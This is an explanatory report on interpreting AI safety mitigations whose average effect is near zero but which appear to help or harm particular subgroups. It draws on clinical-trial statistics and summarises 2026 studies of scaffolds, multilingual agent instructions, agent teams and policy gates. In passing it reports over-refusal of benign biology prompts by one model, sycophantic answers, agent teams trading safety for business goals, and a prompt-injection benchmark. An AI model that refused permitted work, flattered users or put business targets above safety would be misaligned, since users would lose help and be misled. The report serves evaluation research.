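# How to read AI safety mitigations that show no average benefit but appear to help in subgroups

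## What does it mean for a benefit to vanish on average and appear in subgroups?

A safety mitigation is a change that developers make to an AI system so that it does less harm, such as extra training, a new instruction, an output filter, or a second model that reviews each answer before the user sees it. To test a mitigation, evaluators run the system on the same set of requests with and without it and compare how often the system misbehaves. They usually summarize the result as a single average. Sometimes that average hardly changes, but a breakdown by language, topic or model shows a group where the mitigation seems to help substantially, and perhaps another where it seems to hurt. The evaluators then have to decide how much of the breakdown to believe.

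Clinical researchers have long faced the same problem in drug trials that show no benefit overall but an apparent benefit in some patients, such as older ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from them. They call these groups of patients subgroups, and this report uses "slice" for the equivalent in AI tests, which is a part of the test set, or of the tested systems, that shares some feature.

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant, and its written policy forbids the assistant to help anyone get into another person's account. Evaluators write requests that try to get such help, and they count a violation whenever the assistant complies. To test a review step as a mitigation, they run 1,000 requests without it in one arm and 1,000 with it in the other, using the same mix of requests in both. Without the review step, the assistant violates the policy on 20% of requests.

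The effect of the mitigation is the violation rate without it minus the violation rate with it, in percentage points (pp), so a positive number means a safer assistant. The aggregate effect is this difference over the whole test, and a slice effect is the difference within one slice. Evaluators can slice the results by request (its language or topic) or by policy condition. A policy condition is whatever determines the behaviour under test: the model, its instructions, its agent set-up, or the strategy of a user or attacker. For example, if the company runs its assistant on two models, each model is a policy condition and can be its own slice.

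Statisticians call it an interaction when a mitigation's effect differs between slices. The effect may differ only in size. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps against early breast cancer whether or not the tumour has oestrogen receptors, but helps more when it does. A sign flip is an interaction in which the mitigation helps in one slice and harms in another. Trial statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, but their definitions vary. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* also counts a treatment that helps one subgroup and does nothing for another, whereas *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* requires that the alternative treatment be better in the second subgroup. The stricter definition is safer for AI tests because a mitigation that does nothing for half the users raises a different deployment question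 from one that harms them.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose slice 1 holds a share w₁ of the test items, slice 2 a share w₂, and so on, with the shares adding up to one. Let a₁ be the violation rate in slice 1 without the mitigation and b₁ the rate with it. The overall rate without the mitigation is then w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, and the overall rate with it is w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …. Subtracting the second from the first gives

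aggregate effect = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each d is a slice effect. The aggregate is therefore always somewhere between the smallest slice effect and the largest.

The subtraction works only if each subgroup's share is the same in both arms and the effect is measured as a difference between rates. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove that the overall effect is a weighted average of the subgroup effects for such differences, but not for odds ratios (the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen). In their counterexample, a drug raises the risk of an outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women. The odds ratio is 3 for each sex, so any weighted average is also 3, but in a population that is one quarter men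 the overall odds ratio is 2.83. An evaluator who reports odds ratios can therefore find an overall effect that differs from the subgroup effects even when those are identical, which is a good reason to work in percentage points.

### How much of a difference is noise

The 1,000 requests are a sample of all the requests that evaluators could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different violation rate. The standard error measures how far these estimates typically differ from the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for language-model tests. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two arms, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With a 20% violation rate and 1,000 requests in each arm, the standard error is about 1.3 pp for one arm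 and 1.8 pp for the difference.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the mitigation did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a useless mitigation still yields a significant result in about one test out of twenty. The more subgroups an evaluator checks, the more of these false positives they should expect.

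### Three ways to reach zero

The simplest explanation is dilution. Say the review step works only on requests in Swahili, which make up 10% of the test. The violation rate falls from 20% to 10% on those requests and stays at 20% on the rest. The aggregate effect is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 pp. With a standard error of 1.8 pp, the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +4.5 and the p-value is about 0.57, so the aggregate comparison does not detect the effect. In the Swahili slice, with 100 requests per arm, the effect is 10 pp and the standard error is 5 pp, which gives an interval from 0.2 to 19.8 and a p-value just under 0.05.

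The full test has ten times as many items as the slice alone, which cuts the standard error about threefold, but it also cuts the effect tenfold. For an 80% chance of detecting the 1 pp aggregate effect, the evaluators would need roughly 25,000 requests per arm, compared with about 200 Swahili requests per arm to detect the effect in Swahili. The slice result is also imprecise. Its interval runs from almost no benefit to the near-elimination of violations, and a real 10 pp gain would reach significance in only about half of tests this size.

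These standard errors assume that each arm receives independent requests. Running the same requests through both arms usually gives a smaller standard error, because requests that are hard for the assistant without review tend to be hard with it too, and this shared difficulty cancels when the arms are compared. For a coding test of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the standard error for comparing a typical pair of models as 6 pp with different questions, 4 pp with the same questions, and 1 to 2 pp when each model also answers every question many times and the results are averaged. In the invented test, a correlation of 0.5 between the arms would lower the aggregate standard error from 1.8 to about 1.25 pp, which is still too large to detect an effect of 1 pp.

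Other complications increase the uncertainty instead. If the Swahili slice holds 25 requests, each worded four ways, it carries less information than 100 separate requests, perhaps not much more than 25. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the Swahili slice's standard error of 5 pp were 40% too small, the true standard error would be above 8 pp, and the apparent gain would no longer be distinguishable from noise.

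A benefit can also vanish on average because opposite effects in subgroups cancel. Suppose the company runs its assistant on two models, with half the requests going to each. The review step cuts violations from 20% to 12% on model A but raises them from 20% to 28% on model B, perhaps because B drafts less carefully when its instructions mention a reviewer. The average reduction is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0 percentage points. The effect on each model is about three standard errors from zero, so both are fairly well established, and a million more requests would only make the estimate of a zero average more precise. This is a policy-conditional sign flip, meaning that the effect reverses between policy conditions, which here are the two models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports one between two commercial models on identical test items.

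In the third case, weighting, the zero depends on the mix of items the test's designers chose. Suppose the review step gains 10 pp on single messages and loses 10 pp in long conversations. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an average effect of 0. If real traffic is 80% single messages, the effect in use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 pp. If traffic later shifts to 80% long conversations, the effect becomes −6 pp, although neither the assistant nor the mitigation has changed. In general, a gain of g in one slice and a loss of l in the other cancel when the first slice makes up l/(g + l) of the items. For example, a gain of 10 pp and a loss of 2 pp cancel if one item in six comes from the slice that benefits.

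The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Lynn (2026), in *A new mathematical analysis of randomized trials applied to critical care syndromes*, imagines a syndrome that combines two diseases, one that a treatment helps by 0.20 and one that it harms by 0.20. If 80% of the patients in a trial have the first disease and 20% have the second, the trial finds a benefit of 0.12. If the proportions are reversed, it finds a harm of 0.12. Lynn uses this to support a broad and contestable account of failed critical-care trials, but the example is valid even if that account is wrong.

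In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the mix of questions in an AI benchmark affects accuracy by removing some questions of overrepresented kinds. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. These are single models' scores rather than effects of a mitigation, but both are averages weighted by each kind of question's share of the benchmark.

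A confidence interval does not correct for a benchmark that is half long conversations when they make up only one fifth of real traffic. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because it allows for the choice of questions, but it still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. To correct for the difference in mix, the evaluator needs each subgroup's share of real traffic and some reason to think that the subgroup effects measured on test requests also hold for real ones.

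### Failing to find an effect and showing that there is none

An evaluator who sees p = 0.57 in the dilution example may well report that the review step has no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, count this among the most widespread misreadings in science. The interval ran up to +4.5 pp, a benefit equal to more than a fifth of all violations, so the test has not ruled out a worthwhile benefit. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that if replication projects count two non-significant results as a successful replication, researchers can virtually guarantee success by keeping both samples small, because a small enough test will nearly always come out non-significant.

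Equivalence testing can support a claim that an effect is close to zero. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the range of effects too small to matter, which here is ±2 pp for the review step. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true effect above +2 pp and whether they rule out one below −2 pp. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the evaluator may call the effect negligible. As Tomek and colleagues explain, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the dilution example, that interval runs from −1.9 to +3.9 pp, so the result is inconclusive and shows neither an effect nor the absence of one. With 10,000 requests per arm and the same estimate, the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.9 pp, and the evaluator could declare equivalence.

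The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends, because someone who has already seen an interval ending at 3.9 can find reasons for a margin of 4. The margin should reflect the smallest effect that would change a decision, but no formula determines it, and people will disagree about how small that effect is.

A result can also be both statistically significant and negligible. Gringras tested six models inside scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's calls and tools, and decided in advance to treat differences within ±2 pp as negligible. One common scaffold lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 pp. The sample was large enough to show that this drop was different from zero but within the margin.

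However, equivalence in the aggregate is very weak evidence about the slices. In the test with 10,000 requests per arm, the Swahili slice still gains 10 pp. If the mitigation has no effect elsewhere, an aggregate effect of up to 2 pp is compatible with an effect of up to 20 pp in a slice that holds a tenth of the items. If opposite effects in other slices can cancel it out, the effect in that slice could be even larger. An evaluator who wants to say that a mitigation does nothing for Swahili speakers has to run the equivalence test on the Swahili requests, and will need far more than 100 of them.

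### Simpson's paradox

An average that disagrees with its parts may bring Simpson's paradox to mind, but that paradox has another cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces the statistician Edward Simpson's own figures from 1951, which give the number of patients who recovered:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
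| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treated men recovered more often than untreated men, and treated women more often than untreated women, by about 4.4 percentage points in each case, yet the treatment appears to have no benefit overall. Women recovered less often than men with or without treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. This difference lowered the treated group's overall recovery rate by enough that it happened to cancel out the benefit. If both groups had had the same proportion of women, the overall effect would have been about 4.4 percentage points, whatever that proportion was.

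Simpson's paradox cannot occur when both arms have the same mix of subgroups, as they did in the dilution, cancellation and weighting examples. Even then, an improved average can hide losses in some subgroups. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias. Aggregate results improved for most kinds of bias, but results on ambiguous questions about physical appearance got worse. The models answered the same questions before and after the training, so the pattern can be explained by gains outweighing losses in a weighted sum.

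Adding up the raw counts of several trials can produce Simpson's paradox even when each trial is randomised. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, examined 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Comparisons within trials pointed to more heart attacks on the drug. Simple pooling gave the reverse, with heart attack rates of 0.55% on the drug and 0.59% without it, because many trials with few heart attacks had put most of their patients on the drug. Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Pooling changed the sign of the effect in 9 of the 157 meta-analyses they checked, and none of those nine effects was close to significant.

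An AI evaluator runs the same risk when comparing logs from the months before and after a mitigation launched, if attackers made up more of the traffic in one month than in the other. The evaluator can avoid this by computing the effect within each slice and then averaging those effects with a single set of shares. If each slice has the same share of traffic in both arms, the aggregate effect must lie between the smallest and largest slice effects. An aggregate outside that range means the arms had different mixes, perhaps because requests that timed out were dropped from only one arm.

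## Where has this pattern appeared in AI safety tests?

Several AI safety studies from 2026 report effects that are small on average but large in some subgroups. The subgroups are models in some studies and languages or kinds of task in others. Some studies test a mitigation, and others test a way of organising the system's work that happens to change its safety scores.

### One set-up, six models

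Gringras ran the largest of these experiments, to find out whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. Six models from six companies answered the same benchmark questions in four set-ups:

- In the direct set-up, the model receives the question in a single call and answers it. This is the baseline.
- In the ReAct set-up, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. About three quarters of the answers involved no tool at all.
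- In the critic set-up, a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- In the map-reduce set-up, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer these without seeing the original question, and a final call that does see it combines the results.

Only the critic set-up resembles a mitigation, because it is meant to catch bad answers. Developers use ReAct and map-reduce to get more work out of a model, so any change in safety is a side effect.

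The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set (500) for agreeing with whatever the user believes. A refusal set (500) has 125 unsafe requests the model should refuse and 375 harmless ones it should answer. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. The largest exclusion was Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results, which an older Gemini model had in fact produced. The October 2026 version of the study replaces figures that circulated earlier that year.

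With direct calls, 75.9% of answers were safe by the benchmarks' own standards. ReAct and the critic each lowered that rate by 0.8 pp. Their 90% confidence intervals, −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3, lie inside the study's ±2 pp margin, so both effects count as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 pp (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), partly, it seems, because the calls that answer the sub-questions rarely see the multiple-choice options. The models differ a good deal in how they respond:

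| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct (pp) | Critic (pp) | Map-reduce (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy set) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

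In the critic's average of −0.8 pp, a gain of 3.8 pp on Llama 4 partly cancels losses of 3.9 pp each on GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2.

The critic's effect also depends on the kind of question. It raised the share of truthful answers by 4.1 pp and of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 pp, but it lowered accuracy on half of BBQ's questions. Those questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and accuracy on them fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The other half come with a passage that does not contain the answer, so the unbiased reply is that one cannot tell. On these, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. It seems to have made the models more cautious, which helps only when the passage lacks the answer.

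In a follow-up with 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras held the number of calls fixed and changed only the reviewing instructions. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy on all six models, by 2.3 percentage points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy on all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

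BBQ makes up almost a third of the main study's questions, so the critic's near-zero average also depends on BBQ's weight. The published rates imply an effect of about −7.6 pp on BBQ and a modest improvement of about +2.3 pp on the other three benchmarks together.

The clearest example of opposite effects cancelling out is in the sycophancy results under map-reduce. Each question comes from a user who has described their own views, and the safe answer is the one that does not simply follow them. Across the five models with usable data, map-reduce changed the share of safe answers from 33.8% to 34.2%, a non-significant gain of 0.4 pp. On the same 500 questions, Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% (−16.8 pp), while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% (+18.8 pp). GPT-5.2 (+3.3 pp), Mistral Large 2 (+1.2 pp) and DeepSeek V3.2 (−4.2 pp) changed much less. The standard error for a single model is about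 3 pp, so the two large changes are each more than five standard errors from zero.

Four of the five models end up between 29.8% and 33.4% under map-reduce, although they start between 11.0% and 49.0%. Perhaps map-reduce overrides the models' default behavior and makes most of them behave similarly, which would hurt the models that started out well and help those that started out badly.

Gringras looked for another explanation in the sub-questions, some of which repeat the user's politics, values or opinions, so the calls that answer them face the same pressure to agree. Opus 4.6 carried such details over in about half of its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Map-reduce made answers 6.2 pp more sycophantic in cases where the model carried the details over and 4.3 pp less sycophantic in cases where it did not. Weighted by the number of cases, the two effects again cancel almost exactly.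 However, the cases are grouped by what each model did under map-reduce, so this comparison cannot show that the repeated details caused the difference.

### The same instructions in different languages

An effect can also reverse between languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by a treatment itself), Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, in a residential facility where events grow steadily more coercive. The mitigation was an English instruction of roughly 200 tokens telling an agent to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive scenarios and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui gave it to none, two, five, eight or all ten of the agents, had the group talk in either English or Japanese, and ran each combination 15 times, for 150 runs.

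The outcome was a harm index, which a program computed by searching the conversations for keywords and formatting marks. The program measured the shares of utterances with private monologue, sexual content, and protective statements, and converted each share to a common scale. It then added the first two and subtracted the third, so a higher score is worse.

As the number of instructed agents increased from zero to ten, the average index fell steadily in English, from +1.27 to −1.22, and rose steadily in Japanese, from −0.52 to +1.00. Fukui expresses these changes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual runs. The value is −1.844 for English (95% interval −3.238 to −1.060) and +0.771 for Japanese (0.064 to 1.923, p = .038). The two changes average about −0.5 points on the index, so the harm in Japanese cancels roughly 60% of the benefit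 in English, to the extent that the two scales are comparable.

Fukui had not predicted the reversal or preregistered this first study, and explained the result afterwards by looking at what the protective statements said. In Japanese, about 89% of them were general appeals to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change to the rules. Fukui's explanation is that the instruction produced more protective talk in Japanese, but that this talk did not challenge the coercion.

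A second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs. Its first stage compared groups with no instructed agents to groups with ten. The index fell in eight languages, with the largest drops in English (−2.49), Russian (−1.83) and Turkish (−1.64). It rose in the other eight, including Dutch (+1.87), Italian (+1.52) and French (+1.23), which rose the most, and Japanese (+0.77). Weighted equally, the sixteen changes average −0.10, close to zero.

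Two of those figures match figures from the first study, although both should come from new runs. The English one equals the first study's raw change, and the Japanese one equals the first study's g. This may be a coincidence. If the Japanese figure should be the first study's raw change of +1.52, the average becomes −0.05, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The average depends heavily on how the languages are weighted. Without English, it is slightly above zero. If half of all conversations were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other fifteen languages, it would be about −1.2, and the instruction would appear to work well.

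The second stage added groups with three, five or seven instructed agents. In the eight languages where the index had fallen, it declined as the number of instructed agents grew (a slope of −0.49, p < .0001). In the other eight, the slope was +0.20 and not significant. The study therefore supports a benefit in half of the languages but no clear harm across the other half. This is closer to dilution than to cancellation, although Fukui notes substantial upward slopes in Dutch, Italian and French.

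All of these runs used one model. In a final study of 80 runs, Fukui repeated the comparison between English and Japanese on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and concluded that the benefit in English holds across models while the reversal in Japanese depends on the model. Fukui's condition for using a model was that the instruction increased protective statements by more than a fifth in pilot runs, which it did. But in the main runs it did not meet that condition in any of the four combinations of model and language, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.17, so it is unclear what caused the changes in the index.

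### Teams that start with unequal gaps

A mitigation that repairs a fault can only help much where the fault is serious. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on two programming tasks, using five models from Anthropic. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model.

In the sepsis task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. In the recommender task, they write a program that picks 50 news articles, and the safety score is the share of those articles that are not misinformation. Each task also has a business goal, which is low costs for the sepsis program and many page views for the recommender. No program can meet both the business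 goal and the safety goal, so the safety score reflects which goal the agents put first.

Teams generally scored lower than single agents, and the researchers tried several ways to close the gap. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for all the coders before dividing up the work. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table gives the difference from an ordinary team in percentage points of the safety score, so the single-agent columns show the size of the original gap.

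| Model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: safety lead | Sepsis: document | Recommender: single agent | Recommender: safety lead | Recommender: document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +3.1 | +4.9 | −3.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +16.6 | +7.0 | +8.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +12.0 | +7.0 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +13.8 | −0.2 | +8.8 |
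| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +14.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| All models | +24.1 | +26.4 | +15.2 | +12.4 | +1.5 | +5.3 |

On the recommender task, the safety lead had an average effect of +1.5 pp, which is not significant. The effect was +7.0 pp on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but -5.6 pp on Opus 4.1, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Weighting also lowered the average slightly. A plain average of the five models' effects would be +2.6 pp, but the researchers' regression gives more weight to models with more runs, and the two models without a gain had the most runs with a safety lead.

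These differences are small compared with the noise. Scores on the recommender task vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the difference between the averages of two sets of 30 runs has a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

On the sepsis task, the safety lead raised scores by an average of 26.4 pp, but only Opus 4.7, at 23.1 pp, came close to that average. The gain was 78.9 pp on Mythos Preview and zero on Opus 4.1. Much of this difference follows from how far each model's team scored below a single agent, which was almost 60 points for Mythos Preview and only about 5 for Opus 4.1. But the gain can exceed this gap. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap, yet the safety lead raised its team's score by 15.9 pp, to well above that of a single agent.

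The safety document's effect varied by both model and task. On the sepsis task, it helped Mythos Preview far more than any other model. On the recommender task, it lowered only Mythos Preview's score and had almost no effect on Opus 4.6's. An evaluator who had seen only the sepsis results would have wrongly expected Mythos Preview to benefit most on the recommender task. Teams with both the lead and the document scored higher than ordinary teams for every model on both tasks, by 3.5 to 84.2 percentage points.

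Srinivasan and colleagues also studied how the two measures work by having a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems instead to make each coder's decisions more conservative. In ordinary teams, agents noticed harmful results in 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of recommender runs, so a safety lead may have had much less to act on in the recommender task.

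### Gains and costs in different domains

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports an uneven effect on an agent's usefulness. The researchers built a gate that checks each action the agent tries to take, such as cancelling a booking, against a company's written policy. A language model first turns the policy into rules, and a program discards or repairs any that could not work. The gate then applies the resulting rules without calling a model. The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, using Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, as the agent.

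The gate raised task success on airline tasks from 39.2% to 47.6%, a gain of 8.4 pp, but the 95% interval of −1.2 to +18.0 pp includes zero. The effect on consistency was clearer. The chance that the agent would succeed at a task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and the interval for that gain, 2.6 to 25.4 pp, excludes zero. On retail tasks, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, with an interval of −7.9 to +3.5 pp. Because there were 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, the average effect over all tasks is only about +1 pp. It would be about +3 pp if the two domains counted equally. This looks like dilution, with a probable gain in the smaller domain and no clear effect in the larger one.

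Task success measures whether the agent got the job done. The gate improved safety in both domains, cutting the share of the agent's actions that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. These percentages cover only actions that change something, such as a booking or an order, and only the policy clauses that the researchers' checker could test.

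The two domains probably differ because of how the benchmark scores them. On airline tasks, a forbidden action usually leaves the database in the wrong final state, so the benchmark counts the run as a failure. If the gate blocks the action, the agent can try another approach. On retail tasks, an agent can often break a rule and still pass. Of the successful retail runs, 52 of 239 contained a violation without the gate, compared with 11 of 229 when the gate was on.

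Yu and colleagues therefore also counted only the runs that succeeded without a violation. The gate raised the share of these runs by 15.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 6.8 points on retail tasks. The retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points if one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced actions instead of one.

The gate can reduce task success much more in other settings. The researchers also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Some legitimate tasks there have the same structure as an attack, such as acting on a name or account found in a document. In the worst case, the gate reduced success on ordinary tasks by 76 points.

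Biology researchers may have faced a similar burden when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biological research prompts. Some of its 141 prompts are benign and others are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve research or help someone do harm. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave statistically indistinguishable results. Opus 4.7 refused more of the benign prompts but no more of the dual-use ones, because its predecessors' refusal rate on those was already as high as it could go.

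The benchmark summarises this with Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. J fell by about 65%, but this compares whole model versions, so changes other than a stricter safety policy may have contributed.

An overall refusal rate would hide this because it would rise, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in safety. The size of the rise would depend on the share of benign prompts in the test. A test with only dual-use prompts would not have detected any change.

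## How often does chance alone produce a subgroup gain or a reversal?

Suppose a mitigation has no effect, and evaluators test it on 12 slices that share no requests. Each slice still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Because the slices are independent, the chance that none of them gives one is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the evaluators have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant effect where none exists. For k independent tests, this chance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

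Half of these false positives show harm. Each slice therefore has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, and the chance of at least one among the 12 is 26% (1 − 0.975¹²). There is also a 6% chance that one slice shows a significant benefit and another shows a significant harm, which the evaluators could easily report as a sign flip.

Simulated drug trials in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* match the formula. Three patient features that did not change the treatment's effect each gave a false positive in about 5% of trials, and at least one did in about 14%. An AI evaluation can involve far more comparisons. With six models and 20 categories of request, there are 120 tests, so a mitigation with no effect should produce about six false positives, about three of which would look like benefits. If the tests are independent,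 the chance of no false positives is about 0.2%.

Chance also produces large apparent effects in small slices. If the 1,000 requests per arm in the invented review-step test fall into 12 equal slices, each slice has about 83 requests per arm and a standard error of about 6 pp. Even if the review step had no effect, on average the best of the 12 slices would show a gain of about 10 pp, and the worst a loss of the same size. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, note more generally that estimating subgroup effects instead of overall effects automatically makes large estimates more likely.

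### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Aspirin clearly saved lives. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign, picked out the signs with the least promising results and put them together. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the number of deaths within a month:

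| Star sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, and it seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns.

A rough calculation shows that this is unsurprising. If each sign had a twelfth of the patients and aspirin helped them all equally, the true benefit would be about 2.5 pp in every sign, with a standard error of about 1.6 pp. Each sign would then have about a one in fifteen chance of showing no benefit or a harm, and the chance that at least one of the twelve would do so is roughly even.

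Dividing patients by star sign can also produce false gains. CTSU, the Oxford trials unit where Peto worked, gives an example from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. Over the first day or so, the drug cut deaths by 30% overall and by 71% among Leos, and the benefit was not significant in any of the other eleven signs. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, only Scorpios had a significant benefit.

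Readers dismiss an effect confined to Leos, but they find one confined to Swahili requests easier to believe because they can quickly think of reasons for it, such as a shortage of Swahili training data. But a plausible explanation doesn't make the p-value stronger evidence. Peto makes the same complaint about doctors, many of whom act on subgroup effects they find in trial data that are statistically no more reliable than effects by star sign.

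### When a treatment that helps everyone seems to harm some

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes work by Li and colleagues on how often a treatment with the same true benefit for everyone looks harmful in some subgroup. In trials with a significant overall benefit, the chance that at least one subgroup shows harm is about 12% with six subgroups (two features with three levels each) and about 27% with 15 subgroups (five such features). These figures count any estimate in the harmful direction, even if it isn't statistically significant. The chance of a statistically significant harm in any of the 15 subgroups is below 1%, so such a result would deserve a serious look.

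Wang and Hung divided a trial into two subgroups in which the treatment works equally well. The chance that one subgroup appears to be harmed rises as that subgroup gets smaller, up to about 25%. They found that when the subgroups are the same size, both show a significant benefit in only about a quarter of trials, neither does in another quarter, and only one does in the remaining half. These figures fit a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, because each half then has about an even chance of showing a significant benefit.

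These rates are all for treatments that work, and reversals are far more common when the aggregate effect is near zero. If a mitigation does nothing, each slice is as likely to show a loss as a gain, so two slices disagree in sign half the time and twelve almost always include both signs. If the measured aggregate is exactly zero, some slices must show gains and others losses, unless every slice effect is also zero. Opposite signs alone are therefore almost no evidence that the mitigation really helps in some slices and hurts in others.

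### Four corrections applied to one list

Statisticians have several ways to adjust for the number of tests. Suppose the review step shows a gain in each of six languages, with the p-values below. The last column ranks the languages by traffic, an order the evaluators wrote down before the test.

| Language | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Planned order |
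|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 5 |
| English | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 2 |
| Arabic | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 4 |
| Hindi | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 3 |
| French | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 6 |

Without any correction, the first four languages are significant.

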